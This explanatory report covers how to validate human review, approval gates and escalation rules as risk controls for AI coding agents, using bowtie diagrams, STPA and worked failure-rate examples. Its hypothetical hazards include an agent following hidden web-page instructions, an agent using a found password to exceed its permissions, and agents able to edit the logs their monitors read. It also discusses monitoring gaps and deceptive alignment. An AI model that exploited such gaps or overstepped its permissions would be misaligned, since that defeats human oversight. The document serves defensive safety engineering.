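# Validating human review and escalation rules as risk controls for AI systems

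## What procedural safeguards are and what it means to validate them

A procedural safeguard is a risk control that works only if people carry out a set step, such as a review, an approval or an escalation. Chemical plants use many such steps, which they call administrative controls. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* describes these as procedural mechanisms for controlling, monitoring or auditing human performance. Its examples include permit systems and car seals, which are metal or plastic cables that fix a valve open or closed. Someone must authorise a car seal's removal.

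AI developers now rely on the same kind of control. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions such as editing files or running commands. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes the standard safety response for coding agents as an approval gate, in which software sorts the proposed actions, pauses the risky ones and waits for a person to approve or reject them. EU law also requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems, under Article 14 of the AI Act, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues cite in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026).

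Validating a safeguard means gathering evidence that it reduces the risk it is meant to reduce, under the conditions in which it is actually used. This evidence is needed because neither the approval gate nor the law guarantees that the reviewer will catch anything. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, calls for direct evaluation of the timing, effectiveness and failure modes of human review, because heavy workload, incomplete information, badly placed approval gates and automation bias can all weaken it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

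### An invented example and five forms of safeguard

The example from here on is an invented company that runs coding agents around the clock. An automated monitor reads what the agents do and flags cases for review. It raises 120 flags a day, or one every twelve minutes on average. One reviewer is always on duty and either closes each flag or passes it to an incident lead, who can stop an agent's run.

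The company could use people in five ways:

- Approval before an action. The agent waits until a person agrees. Since nobody can approve everything, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and keeps human review for those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence.
- Review after a flag. The agent acts first, and a person looks at the case because a monitor or a colleague marked it.
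- Periodic sampling. A person draws cases on a schedule, flagged or not. This is slow, but it can turn up problems that the monitor never flagged.
- Escalation to someone with more authority. A reviewer who finds a risk but cannot deal with it hands it on. An escalation rule lays down which cases must go to whom, how fast, and what that person may do.
- Notification of outsiders. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead suspends the use of an AI tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor.

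These forms fail in different ways. If the reviewer falls asleep, an approval gate stops the agent, but under a flagging system the agent keeps going while its flags go unread.

### The contrast with technical safeguards

A technical safeguard works without anyone's attention at the moment of danger. If the company's agents work from accounts that lack permission to delete the production database, the software blocks the command at any hour. By contrast, a rule that agents may delete data only after the reviewer agrees depends on who is on shift and how the shift is going. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Handbook for Process Safety in Laboratories and Pilot Plants* (2023) ranks engineered controls above administrative ones.

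Procedures still have a role because technical limits cover only what someone has specified in advance. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that when designers cannot fully define beforehand what a system may do, someone has to keep judging cases as they arise. For example, a permission can protect a named database, but a person has to judge whether a change to the login code is a repair or a back door.

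Many arrangements mix the two kinds. For example, software can very reliably block an action until someone clicks "approve", but it can't ensure that the person first reads what they are approving.

A written instruction to the agent belongs to neither kind. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study with 35 developers of agentic products, participants worried that agents could still violate access and safety rules that existed only as agent policy. They also worried about automated checkers. When one language model judges another's output, the check has some of the same unpredictability it is meant to contain, and one participant called this "another point of failure". If the invented company's monitor is a language model, its flags are uncertain for the same reason.

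### What "a human is in the loop" leaves out

People often describe any of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop", which doesn't specify what the human can do. Manheim and Homewood divide supervision into control and oversight. Control operates before or during the system's activity and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives to improve. Oversight can prevent harm only through a control. For instance, when a detector alerts a person to an anomaly, the person still needs a way to intervene.

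In the hypothetical company, the reviewer who reads a flag is doing oversight, while the incident lead exercises control by stopping the run. If the lead loses that authority or can't be reached for an hour, the company still has a human in the loop, but that person can do little except record what happened.

Authority is also useless if it comes too late. Manheim and Homewood warn of cases where the time to harm is shorter than the time a person needs to understand and react. Time to harm is the time between a dangerous action and the point after which stopping it no longer prevents the harm. For example, an agent can copy a customer file to an outside address in seconds, faster than any reviewer can read a flag. They also argue that real-time human oversight is not meaningful when language models change code in complex systems, because even the people who develop such a system often do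 not understand what a change will do. They support this with argument rather than measurement, and the argument is stronger for some actions than for others. A reviewer may not know what a rewritten scheduling module will do, but may still recognise at once that a command switches off the logs.

Sometimes a reviewer's only job is to approve a decision that the computer has in effect already made. Manheim and Homewood call this a veneer of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They say an overseer needs permission to act, the skill and willingness to do so, a correct picture of the situation, coordination with others on duty, and an available intervention that would address the risk at hand.

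Control and oversight are not always clearly distinct. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. Managers can describe it as one system with a human in the loop, or as an automated system with human oversight. Manheim and Homewood hold that, under either description, the developer or deployer has to argue that the arrangement is sufficient for the specific risk, and cannot do so just by pointing out that a human is involved.

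### Four claims that need different evidence

A company that defends its review step may be claiming that the procedure exists, that it is well designed, that people follow it, or that it reduces risk. These claims are easy to confuse, but only evidence that the procedure reduces risk validates it.

Existence is the easy one. The company produces its review policy, the duty roster and the incident lead's phone number.

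Checking a procedure's design means working through it to see whether every flag has an owner, whether the reviewer sees enough to judge the flag, and whether the lead can act in time. This can expose faults. When Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system, they found that the division of responsibility between two formally designated overseers could become unclear. But reading the policy won't show how many bad commands a reviewer notices at the end of a night shift.

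The company needs records to support the third claim. Suppose its logs show that reviewers closed all 120 flags every day, each within the target time. Auditors would call this evidence of operating effectiveness, but a reviewer who closed every flag unread could produce the same logs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) raises the same objection to reports of large volumes of agent-written code passing through human gates. The volume does not measure the depth of review, the defects that escaped or whether the gate changed any verdicts.

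The fourth claim is about harm. Gaube and colleagues include it in their definition of human oversight, and they measure oversight's effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harms. AIChE's conditions for calling a control a barrier also include effectiveness, along with independence and auditability.

Other fields have separate terms for these things. The *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from NIST, the US standards institute, has assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". Food safety makes a sharper distinction. FAO/WHO's *Guidelines for the Validation of Food Safety Control Measures* (2008) defines validation as obtaining evidence that a measure can control a hazard to a specified outcome if staff carry it out properly. Where possible, this is done before the measure goes into full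 use. Monitoring and verification come later and check that the measure is working as intended. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) lets a business rely on an earlier validation only if the conditions of use are the same.

The food definition needs one change before it fits a human reviewer. Its condition, "if staff carry it out properly", is easy to check in cooking. Once researchers have established what a given temperature does to the bacteria, the kitchen only has to watch the thermometer. But a tired reviewer can follow every written step and still miss a bad command. Validation therefore has to test whether reviewers notice bad commands under their ordinary workload and with the information they ordinarily get.

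Many developers do not know how to produce such evidence. *The Perils of Agency* reports that the developers it studied lacked methods for validating, after deployment, that their chosen controls were reducing risk.

### Misses, false alarms and failure on demand

A reviewer can get a flag wrong by letting a dangerous case through (a miss) or by treating a harmless case as dangerous (a false alarm). Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. An overseer who steps in on weaker evidence will miss fewer dangerous cases but raise more false alarms.

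Suppose the invented company's monitor raises its 3,600 flags over 30 days, and 30 of them mark dangerous actions. The reviewers pass 24 of the 30 to the incident lead and close the other 6, a miss rate of 20%. They also pass on 180 of the 3,570 harmless flags. This false alarm rate is only about 5%, but nearly nine in ten of the 204 cases the lead now has to look at are harmless.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. These reviewers decided about 95% of the flags correctly, but they would have scored 99% by closing every flag unread, even though that would have stopped nothing.

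Engineers avoid this mistake by counting only the occasions when a control is needed, which they call demands. AIChE describes a demand as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail", and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the control fails on such an occasion. The harmless flags are not demands to stop an agent, so nearly all of the reviewers' work contributes nothing to the estimate, which is based on 30 cases.

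The figure also depends on how much of the chain it covers. Suppose the lead stops 21 of the 24 dangerous runs in time and reaches the other 3 too late. Reviewers and lead together have failed on 9 demands out of 30, a probability of failure of 0.3. Now suppose the agents took 10 more dangerous actions that the monitor never flagged. The chain as a whole has failed on 19 out of 40, or 0.475. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple metric for situations where nothing better exists, namely coverage times detection times remediation. With the company's numbers it comes to

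(30/40) × (24/30) × (21/24) = 21/40 = 0.525,

which is the share of dangerous actions that the company stopped in time.

A real company would not know most of these numbers. A miss may leave no trace unless it leads to harm, and people disagree about what counts as a miss. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports that reviewers agreed only moderately about the risk of 125 hand-labelled agent actions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The two kinds of error are also linked over time, because each escalation uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In the same paper's model of a reviewer who tires, safety peaks at an escalation rate below 100%. The model was run on scored data and not tested with human reviewers, so the result is a reason to look for the effect in a real team but doesn't show how large it would be there.

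Food inspectors have validated a human step despite such difficulties. FAO/WHO describe how New Zealand's authorities assessed a new way of inspecting slaughtered cattle for tapeworm cysts. The old method required inspectors to slice many tissues, which spread microbes, and the new one kept slicing to a minimum. The new method had to protect consumers at least as well as the old one, under which an average of 1.1 people a year caught the parasite nationwide. Experiments measured how many cysts each method missed, and a mathematical model used the miss rates to estimate infections, giving 1.3 a year for the new method.

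The authorities accepted this as the same level of protection, given the uncertainties. Every version of the inspection detected less than 25% of cases, which was tolerable because the parasite was very rare in the national herd. The comparison was between two inspections, so it doesn't show how much either achieves compared with no inspection. It also holds only for New Zealand's conditions, and the guidelines warn that a country with more infected cattle would probably not get the same result. The invented company, with 40 dangerous actions a month, could not justify such a low detection rate by arguing that cases are rare.

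## Placing human review and escalation on a bowtie diagram

Human review or escalation can reduce a risk only if it comes at a point where someone can still change the outcome. Safety engineers look for that point with a bowtie diagram, which has causes on the left, one loss-of-control event in the middle and consequences on the right. Controls are placed on the lines that connect these parts.

According to *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017), bowties first appeared in the 1980s in documents from the chemical company ICI and some Australian courses. They spread after the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster criticised how poorly the North Sea oil and gas industry understood its hazards. Many companies then wrote their own rules for drawing them, and the results ranged "from excellent to abysmal". The Center for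 Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, responded with a joint book, *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, which sets out common terms and criteria.

### Building the diagram step by step

The team starts with the hazard, the activity or material that could do harm. Manton and colleagues want it described in detail, because a vague hazard produces a vague diagram. They would write "storing 50 tons of LPG in a bullet" (a type of pressurised tank), not just "LPG". The invented company could write "coding agents that can change production code and read customer records, running day and night", since "AI" alone would be useless as a hazard.

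The top event, which comes next, is the moment when people lose control of the hazard. Harm may still be some way off, and there is time to act. The company chooses "an agent acts outside its authorised scope" as its top event.

The recommended order is to list consequences before causes, because a team that has agreed how bad things could get will describe the causes better. The team writes down the worst credible outcome of the top event if nothing intervenes afterwards. Primatech's *How to Perform Bow Tie Analysis*, a consultancy's guide, recommends writing "Groundwater contamination by toluene" rather than "Environmental impact", because different harms call for different controls. The company drawing the diagram writes "criminals use stolen customer records for fraud" and "customers cannot log in for a day because an agent deleted the production database".

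The causes, which the bowtie literature calls threats, follow. Each must be enough to bring about the top event without help from another cause if no control stands in the way. Manton and colleagues also rule out the failure of a control as a cause. Their example is a car whose brakes fail while it stands in a garage. Nobody loses control of it, so the cause to write down is driving at speed. The company has two causes:

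- An agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and follows them.
- An agent that lacks a permission finds an engineer's password in a log file and uses it to finish its task.

"The reviewer misses a flag" does not belong on this list. If no agent has done anything wrong, a missed flag hurts nobody.

The team then adds barriers in the order they would act. A preventive barrier lies to the left of the top event and can by itself stop a cause from leading to it. A mitigative barrier lies to the right and limits the consequences.

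Finally, the team asks what could weaken each barrier. Such a condition is called a degradation factor, and a measure that keeps it from weakening the barrier is a degradation control. Manton and colleagues give the example of a petrol tank alarm that needs an operator to respond. The alarm may break, or the operator may not see it, know what to do, or be physically or mentally fit to respond. The same problems can arise when a person reads flags. The company might list "the night reviewer has 40 unread flags" as a degradation factor and "a second reviewer comes on duty when the queue passes 15" as its control.

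These side branches are the main thing a bowtie adds to older hazard studies, which allow for a rough failure probability but otherwise assume that controls work as intended. The Buncefield fuel depot in England burned in December 2005 after a tank overflowed. The tank had a switch meant to shut off the flow, but workers had taken it out of service for maintenance a few months earlier and had not put it back correctly.

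The 2017 papers use "safeguards" to mean degradation controls. This can confuse readers because the word has a much broader meaning in "procedural safeguard". The final book dropped the narrower usage.

### Which controls count as barriers

CCPS and the Energy Institute allow a control onto the main lines of the diagram only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

An effective barrier does its job when needed and to the intended standard. Primatech requires preventive barriers, on the left of the diagram, to stop the cause completely, but allows mitigative barriers, on the right, to only reduce the harm.

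An independent barrier works even if the others on its line have failed, and the cause cannot disable it. Primatech lists errors by the same person among the things that can defeat several barriers at once. If the company's reviewer both approves risky commands and reads the flags, a drowsy reviewer can approve a bad command and then miss the flag on it. A monitor that reads logs is a poor barrier against an agent that can edit them, because the agent could disable it.

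An auditable barrier leaves enough evidence, such as test results or inspection records, for someone else to check that its design is adequate and that people follow it.

Active barriers, which respond to events, must also detect what is going wrong, decide what to do and act to stop it. Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018), in a conference paper also called *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, explain that this requirement guards against the common mistake of listing a single piece of equipment as a barrier. An emergency shutdown valve stops nothing until a sensor detects high pressure and a controller decides to close it. Likewise, a button that stops an agent does nothing until something detects a problem and someone decides to press it.

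Manton and colleagues sort barriers by who or what performs each part of the barrier. The last column of the table applies their types to the invented company.

| Barrier type | Detects | Decides | Acts | Industrial example | Coding-agent equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive hardware | Not applicable | Not applicable | Works by being there | Blast wall | An account with no permission to delete the database |
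| Continuous hardware | Not applicable | Not applicable | Technology, all the time | Ventilation | Software that masks customers' names in every file an agent opens |
| Active hardware | Technology | Technology | Technology | Pressure sensor, controller and shutdown valve | A filter that recognises an upload to an unknown address and cuts the connection |
| Active hardware and human | Technology | Person | Technology or person | Gas alarm, after which an operator decides to evacuate | A monitor flags a run, the reviewer judges it and the incident lead stops it |
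| Active human | Person | Person | Person, using technology | An operator on a walk-round finds a leak and presses the stop button | An engineer reading logs notices a strange command and stops the run |

The list runs roughly from strongest to weakest. Manton and colleagues usually put passive hardware at the top, and a barrier with one human element above one that is human throughout. This order is a rule of thumb, and passive barriers can fail. At Buncefield, the walls around the tanks leaked because the sealant in their joints gave way.

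A written procedure fails the detect-decide-act test because it can't do any of the three, and neither can training, a policy or a good safety culture. *Representing Human Factors in Bowties as per the new CCPS/EI Book* (2017) excludes training, competence, safety culture and leadership from the main lines but treats them as essential to keeping the barriers working. So the company's escalation policy normally goes on a side branch as a degradation control, while the reviewer who reads a flag, recognises the danger and stops the run can go on the main line.

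The word "normally" is needed because practice varies. A crane diagram from Britain's human-factors institute shows a "Planning and Lifting Procedure" as a barrier against loads that are too heavy. This is defensible if the label refers to people who check the weight, compare it with the crane's limit and refuse lifts that exceed it. Those people would detect, decide and act, and the document would only tell them how. If a company lists a procedure as a barrier but cannot say who detects, decides and acts, the control belongs on a side branch.

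In the invented company, the monitor detects and the reviewer decides, but the reviewer can't stop a run, so the incident lead acts. None of the three can stop an agent alone, so together they make one barrier.

It would be tempting to draw three, and the error would be large. In the month described earlier, the monitor missed 25% of the dangerous actions, the reviewers missed 20% of those it flagged, and the lead was too late for 12.5% of those passed on. If these were three separate barriers, any one of which could stop the agent alone, an analyst might multiply the rates:

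0.25 × 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.00625.

That is one failure in 160, but the chain actually failed 19 times in 40 because every part had to work for the agent to stop.

Johnson and colleagues describe a bowtie drawn without applying the tests. A drilling contractor's diagram for well control, which means keeping oil and gas from escaping during drilling, listed 20 preventive and 32 mitigative "barriers" because the contractor had included everything connected with the top event. Johnson and colleagues think the main danger of such a diagram is that managers and crews come to believe an accident can't happen with so many barriers. When the tests are applied, Johnson and colleagues expect one to five barriers between a cause and the top event, though there are often more between the top event and a consequence.

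### How bowties go wrong about people

The human-factors institute behind the crane diagram is the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF). McLeod and Randle (2017), in *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management*, summarise its criticism of how bowties deal with people. The white paper began with a half-day workshop of about 30 people from industries such as nuclear power, rail and healthcare, and went through several rounds of review. Its 33 recommendations are therefore the judgement of experienced practitioners, and nobody has tested them by experiment in the process. Its members had eight concerns about the people who draw bowties:

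- They show human error as a cause and add barriers against it, when they should be strengthening the real barriers.
- They count too many barriers, most of which would fail the usual criteria.
- They write performance specifications for equipment but hardly ever for people.
- They put the top event too late, when harm is about to follow.
- They leave out how the wider organisation affects people at the front line.
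- They have unrealistic expectations of what people will do in the conditions in which the barrier has to work.
- They describe work as the office imagines it and not as people really do it.
- They give the workforce diagrams that are of little use in daily operation.

The complaint about human error matters most for AI review. If the invented company draws "reviewer makes a mistake" as a cause, it will look for barriers against mistakes and will probably come up with reminders and more training. If it draws the mistake as a degradation factor on the flag-review barrier, the next question is what else could weaken that barrier. The answer might be something more training wouldn't fix, such as the monitor showing only the last command and not the ten before it, or the lead's phone being off.

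A company that wants to study mistakes closely can still do so on a separate, lower-level bowtie. There the mistake may appear as a cause, and the degradation controls from the main diagram are drawn as barriers. McLeod and Randle let the organisation decide how many levels to use. One extra level about night shifts might be enough for the company.

The CIEHF also gives an example of a performance specification for a person, in this case a crane driver. The driver should hear and understand the overload alarm within one second and be able to stop the crane within three seconds of the alarm. The driver must also be able to tell, before lifting a load, if the alarm isn't working. The specification doesn't let the driver judge whether to stop, only how to bring the load down safely afterwards.

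A flag reviewer has a much harder job than this driver. Nearly all of the company's flags are harmless, so the reviewer's main task is the judgement that the crane specification removes. The company could follow the same approach as the crane specification by having the reviewer pause every flagged run before judging it. That would mean 120 interruptions a day, but the runs would not continue while the reviewer reads.

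The CIEHF recommends that every control have an owner with enough authority to keep it working. This is rarely the person who carries out the control, since a reviewer, for example, cannot hire a second reviewer. The CIEHF also recommends that organisations treat every barrier as critical and investigate any barrier failure as a potentially serious incident. If an organisation will not spend the time and money to keep checking a control, it should take that control off the main line. This rule would be demanding for AI companies, because calling human review a barrier would commit them to staffing and checking it.

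### The same review on either side of the top event

In one line of the company's diagram, an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to copy a customer file to an outside address. If the agent's account can't open customer records, the attempt fails. If it can, an approval gate may pause the command so that the reviewer can refuse it. Both controls are preventive because they can stop the agent before it acts outside its scope.

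Now suppose the gate's software classes the command as low-risk and lets it through. The agent then opens the file, which is the top event. The monitor has nothing to flag until then, so flag review can't prevent the top event. It is mitigative here, because the reviewer and the lead may still stop the run before the file goes anywhere.

The company could instead choose "customer data leave the company" as its top event. Opening the file is then only a step towards that event, and stopping the run before the upload prevents the event. Flag review becomes a preventive barrier, even though the monitor, the reviewer and the lead have not changed.

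| Human step | Top event: an agent acts outside its authorised scope | Top event: customer data leave the company |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Preventive | Preventive |
| Flag review with escalation to the lead | Mitigative | Preventive if the lead can stop the run before the upload |
| Weekly sampling of logs | Usually a degradation control, because it reveals what the monitor misses | Usually a degradation control |
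| Warning customers after a theft | Mitigative | Mitigative |

Under the new label, flag review has to meet a stricter test, because a preventive barrier must stop the cause completely. Suppose one agent spends 40 minutes gathering records before it sends them. If a reviewer reads the flag within 12 minutes and a lead stops the run 10 minutes later, they have 18 minutes to spare. Another agent sends the file five seconds after opening it, so the same two people, working just as fast, would be too late. On that second agent's line of the diagram, flag review is not a preventive barrier, though it might limit the damage by stopping the agent before it sends a second file.

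No rule determines the right top event. Wolters Kluwer's *The bowtie method*, a page from a vendor of bowtie software, calls the choice largely subjective and pragmatic, and says teams often reword the top event after drawing the rest of the diagram. Primatech advises choosing a moment that does not crowd the diagram onto one side. McLeod and Randle connect the choice to company culture. An organisation that trusts its systems tends to rely on the left side, while one that doubts them but prides itself on getting out of trouble tends to rely more on the right.

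The claim "our human review is preventive" therefore means little until the company names the top event. A company could make its review sound stronger by moving the top event closer to the harm, which is one of the faults on the CIEHF's list. For a coding agent, the earlier event is more useful in practice because the company then has to identify something other than flag review that could stop the agent before it exceeds its scope.

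### Bowties drawn for AI

Published AI bowties tend to cover a much larger hazard than one company's coding agents. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches one in a table comparing risk analysis methods. Its central event is "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent". The causes include deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals. The preventive barriers include red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), limits on computing power, and tools for interpreting the model's internals. Human-in-the-loop oversight is on the right of the diagram as a mitigative barrier, alongside an internationally coordinated shutdown and a prepared incident response.

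The diagram is only an illustration, but applying the barrier tests to it reveals a problem. If people have lost effective control of the agent, it is unclear what a person in the loop could still do. Either the loss is partial, and the diagram should name the powers people keep, or the human step comes too late to work. Some of the preventive entries are also incomplete. An interpretability tool may detect a problem, but someone has to decide what it means and act on it. Red teaming happens before the moment of danger and can reveal weaknesses in other controls, so it looks more like a degradation control. A hard limit on computing power could qualify as a passive barrier if the agent can't get around it.

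A preprint from June 2026 goes further and calculates with such a diagram. It also puts human overrides on the right. It takes the barriers' failure rates from expert opinion and published literature, and treats the barriers as independent. Such estimates can make assumptions explicit and show which ones most affect the result. They can't validate a human override, because they reflect what people expect of overrides, not how often real ones work.

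McLeod and Randle doubt such figures even for a much simpler control. Their bowtie includes a warning in a doctor's prescribing software, which should appear when a treatment is dangerous for a patient. So many things could defeat the warning, and often did, that they considered it futile to quantify its chance of failure. They benefited instead from seeing that patients' safety depended on the warning and from finding out what could defeat it. The AI sketches offer less of this benefit because "human-in-the-loop oversight" does not specify whose screen to check.

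### Linear causes, separate barriers and STPA

Critics object that a bowtie depicts an accident as a linear chain of events with separate barriers across its path. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set the method aside for this reason when they studied coding agents inside an AI developer. They think bowties trace harm to the failure of individual parts, and so miss dangers that arise when working parts interact badly. They also think bowties need a clear triggering event, which may not exist when people lose control gradually.

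McLeod and Randle reject the criticism that the bowtie method assumes linear causes. They argue that a bowtie only records that some control can block the path to harm, whatever the mechanism. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, a conference abstract, similarly defends bowties as summaries of the controls an organisation relies on. This defence is sound but limited. A team can draw a control against a complicated interaction, but it has to discover the interaction first, and the diagram gives little help with that. McLeod and Randle concede that many users think in simple causal chains.

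System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such interactions. It treats a system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the controllers, commands and feedback, ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally ask why that might happen.

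A command can be unsafe in four ways, which are easy to try on the incident lead's order to stop a run:

- The lead does not give the order when it is needed.
- The lead gives it when it is not needed, for example halfway through a database repair that then leaves the data unusable.
- The lead gives it at the wrong time, such as after the agent has sent the file.
- The stop lasts for the wrong length of time. Somebody restarts the agent before anyone has changed the password that it found.

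A team drawing a bowtie would probably think of the missing order but might well overlook the early restart, because at first the barrier appears to have worked. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be particularly difficult where people control AI systems, because the two can work at very different speeds.

Carlucci and colleagues give an example close to the company's own. The oversight team orders the system to kill an agent, but only after the agent has produced something dangerous. One explanation is that the team saw the need in time but the organisation's approval process delayed the order. Another is that the warning sat in a queue. Either delay can result from the design of the process, without a broken component or a careless person, and a single box labelled "flag review" on the diagram would hide it.

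They also question whether barriers are as separate as they look. They point out that Anthropic and OpenAI describe their monitoring of internal agents as taking place after a session ends. The monitor's score may therefore arrive after a person has already reviewed the agent's code and merged it into the main codebase. The monitor and the code review might look like two layers of protection on a bowtie, yet the reviewer may be deciding without the monitor's score.

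The reviewer may not be independent of the agent either. The agent supplies an explanation with its code, and Carlucci and colleagues expect a reviewer who reads the explanation to look for confirmation of what the agent intended. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time could do this. On the bowtie, this means the cause is influencing the barrier.

The same pressures can also weaken several barriers at once. Over several months, a company might allow more exceptions to its permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave its review staff unchanged while the agents produce more code. Each decision may be reasonable on its own. Carlucci and colleagues looked for this pattern using another technique, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which is used to study how ordinary variations in work can add up.

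These are plausible ways for oversight to fail, but the evidence for them is limited. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic developer from public documents and say they have not confirmed that any of the patterns occur in practice. They used a language model to generate candidate scenarios, and other analysts might have produced a different set. Barrett and colleagues did not compare STPA with other methods. Neither paper shows that a company using STPA would have fewer accidents than one using bowties.

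The two methods are easier to combine than the dispute suggests, because they meet different needs. McLeod and Randle see no reason a bowtie can't start from the results of a systems analysis. The analysis would identify a dangerous interaction, and the bowtie would show which controls could interrupt it and what might weaken them. Manton and colleagues argue that the diagram is also practical, because operators and managers struggle with hundreds of pages of hazard analysis and want a short, visual account of what protects them.

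In the invented company, the team might find through STPA that the lead waits for a manager's consent before stopping a customer's project. The team would add this to the bowtie as a degradation factor on the flag-review barrier, with standing permission to stop any run as its degradation control. If the team finds that the monitor reads logs only after a run has ended, no degradation control will make flag review prevent data theft during the run. The team then has to take flag review off the left side of the diagram for that kind of theft until someone rebuilds the monitor.

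A gradual loss of control is harder to draw. If reviewers approve slightly riskier commands every month, no single approval marks the moment the company lost control. The team can choose a threshold, such as "reviewers miss more than 30% of dangerous flags", as the top event of a lower-level bowtie, but it would then have to measure that rate.

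## Writing a review step and an escalation rule that can be tested

A bowtie diagram shows where a human step is needed. Before anyone can test that step, the company has to write down what its people must do, precisely enough that an observer can tell when they have failed. "Reviewers promptly escalate suspicious activity" is too vague, because two reviewers can disagree about what is suspicious and a manager can call almost any delay prompt.

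*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for connecting tests of an AI system to the deployment decision. The method requires a review threshold, an owner, a set response and evidence that detection is faster than the harm for every monitored signal. Srivastava says nobody has yet validated the method in practice. These requirements are still worth writing down, because a tester can't check a deadline or threshold that nobody has set. The table extends the idea to the invented company's whole review step.

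| Element | First draft | Version that can fail a test |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspicious behaviour | A monitor score above 0.8, or any use of a password that nobody gave the agent |
| Information shown | Relevant context | The flagged command, the ten before it, the agent's task and its permissions |
| Decision rule | Escalate if concerned | Escalate if the agent went beyond its task, or if six minutes are too few to tell |
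| Authority | Reviewers can raise concerns | The reviewer can pause any run, and the incident lead can end or restart it |
| Deadline | Promptly | The reviewer decides within 16 minutes of the flag |
| If nobody answers | Not mentioned | Software pauses the run when a flag has waited 10 minutes |
| Owner | The safety team | The head of operations, by name |
| Record | Reviews are logged | The time of each step, what was on the screen, the decision and the reason |
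| Pass mark | Reviewers perform well | Reviewers miss at most 10% of dangerous flags and escalate at most 10% of harmless ones |

### Choosing what goes into each entry

The trigger can be a score or a named event. A score covers behaviour that nobody listed in advance, and the company can adjust it if it produces too many or too few flags. A named event, such as the use of a stray password, is easier to check because it either happened or did not. The company can use both with little extra effort.

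More information helps the reviewer judge but takes longer to read. Its source also matters. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NUREG-1852, 2007) covers operators who work valves and switches by hand during a fire at a nuclear plant. It warns that instruments sharing one power supply can fail together and still look normal, so operators need a second, separate reading where a fire could cause this. An agent's log and the agent's own account of its work can mislead a reviewer in the same way. The reviewer can check them against a record of network traffic from another system.

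The decision rule can be a checklist or a general standard. Reviewers apply a checklist more consistently, but it misses dangers that its writers didn't foresee. A standard such as "serious risk" covers more, but reviewers will interpret it in different ways. Either kind of rule has to cover cases that the reviewer can't decide. Under the company's rule, reviewers send these cases to the lead, because a needless call takes some of the lead's time, while a wrongly closed flag can lead to the loss of customer data.

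Srivastava is strictest about the authority entry. Under this method, a claim of human oversight counts as refuted if the reviewer cannot block or reverse the action, however well they spot problems.

#### One approver or two

A second approver can catch the first one's mistake. *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (Miché and Périnet, 2009) describes a method from the French industrial-risk institute INERIS. It also reports that French government guidance grades human barriers by confidence level, and that analysts may rely more on barriers with higher levels. Without special justification, an operator's own action gets level 1 at most, while a re-check by a third party can get level 2. Under certain conditions, the INERIS method gives level 2 to a barrier without a third party.

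How much a second person adds depends on what the two must agree about. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of dangerous commands, and their misses are unrelated. If both must approve a command before it runs, a dangerous one gets through only when both miss it:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

If both must agree before anyone stops a run, the stop fails whenever either of them misses the danger:

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36.

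The second reviewer cuts the failures to a fifth in the first arrangement and nearly doubles them in the second.

Even the 4% is optimistic, because it assumes that the two reviewers fail independently. Reviewers who read the same screen and trust the same explanation may miss the same commands, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Srivastava recommends using a range when nobody has shown that two controls fail independently. If each reviewer misses 20% of the dangerous commands, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Miché and Périnet also have the analyst look for a common cause of failure before combining human barriers.

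Two approvers therefore make sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the production database, as long as the second doesn't see the first one's decision. One person should be enough to pause a run.

#### Stopping or continuing by default

The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. Stopping the run by default protects the company while the reviewer is away, as an approval gate does. But most of these stops would be unnecessary, and some would do damage, such as interrupting a database repair halfway. Continuing by default avoids those stops but gives up that protection.

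The choice should depend on whether someone can undo the action. Srivastava sorts an agent's actions into four classes:

- no effect outside the system
- effects that software can reverse automatically
- effects that people can reverse with effort or compensation
- irreversible effects

The specification then gives the lowest class that requires a person's approval. The company could let the run continue while flags in the first two classes await an answer, and pause it for unanswered flags in the other classes. It could also write a rule for database repairs that pauses the agent only at the next safe point.

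#### Owner, record and pass mark

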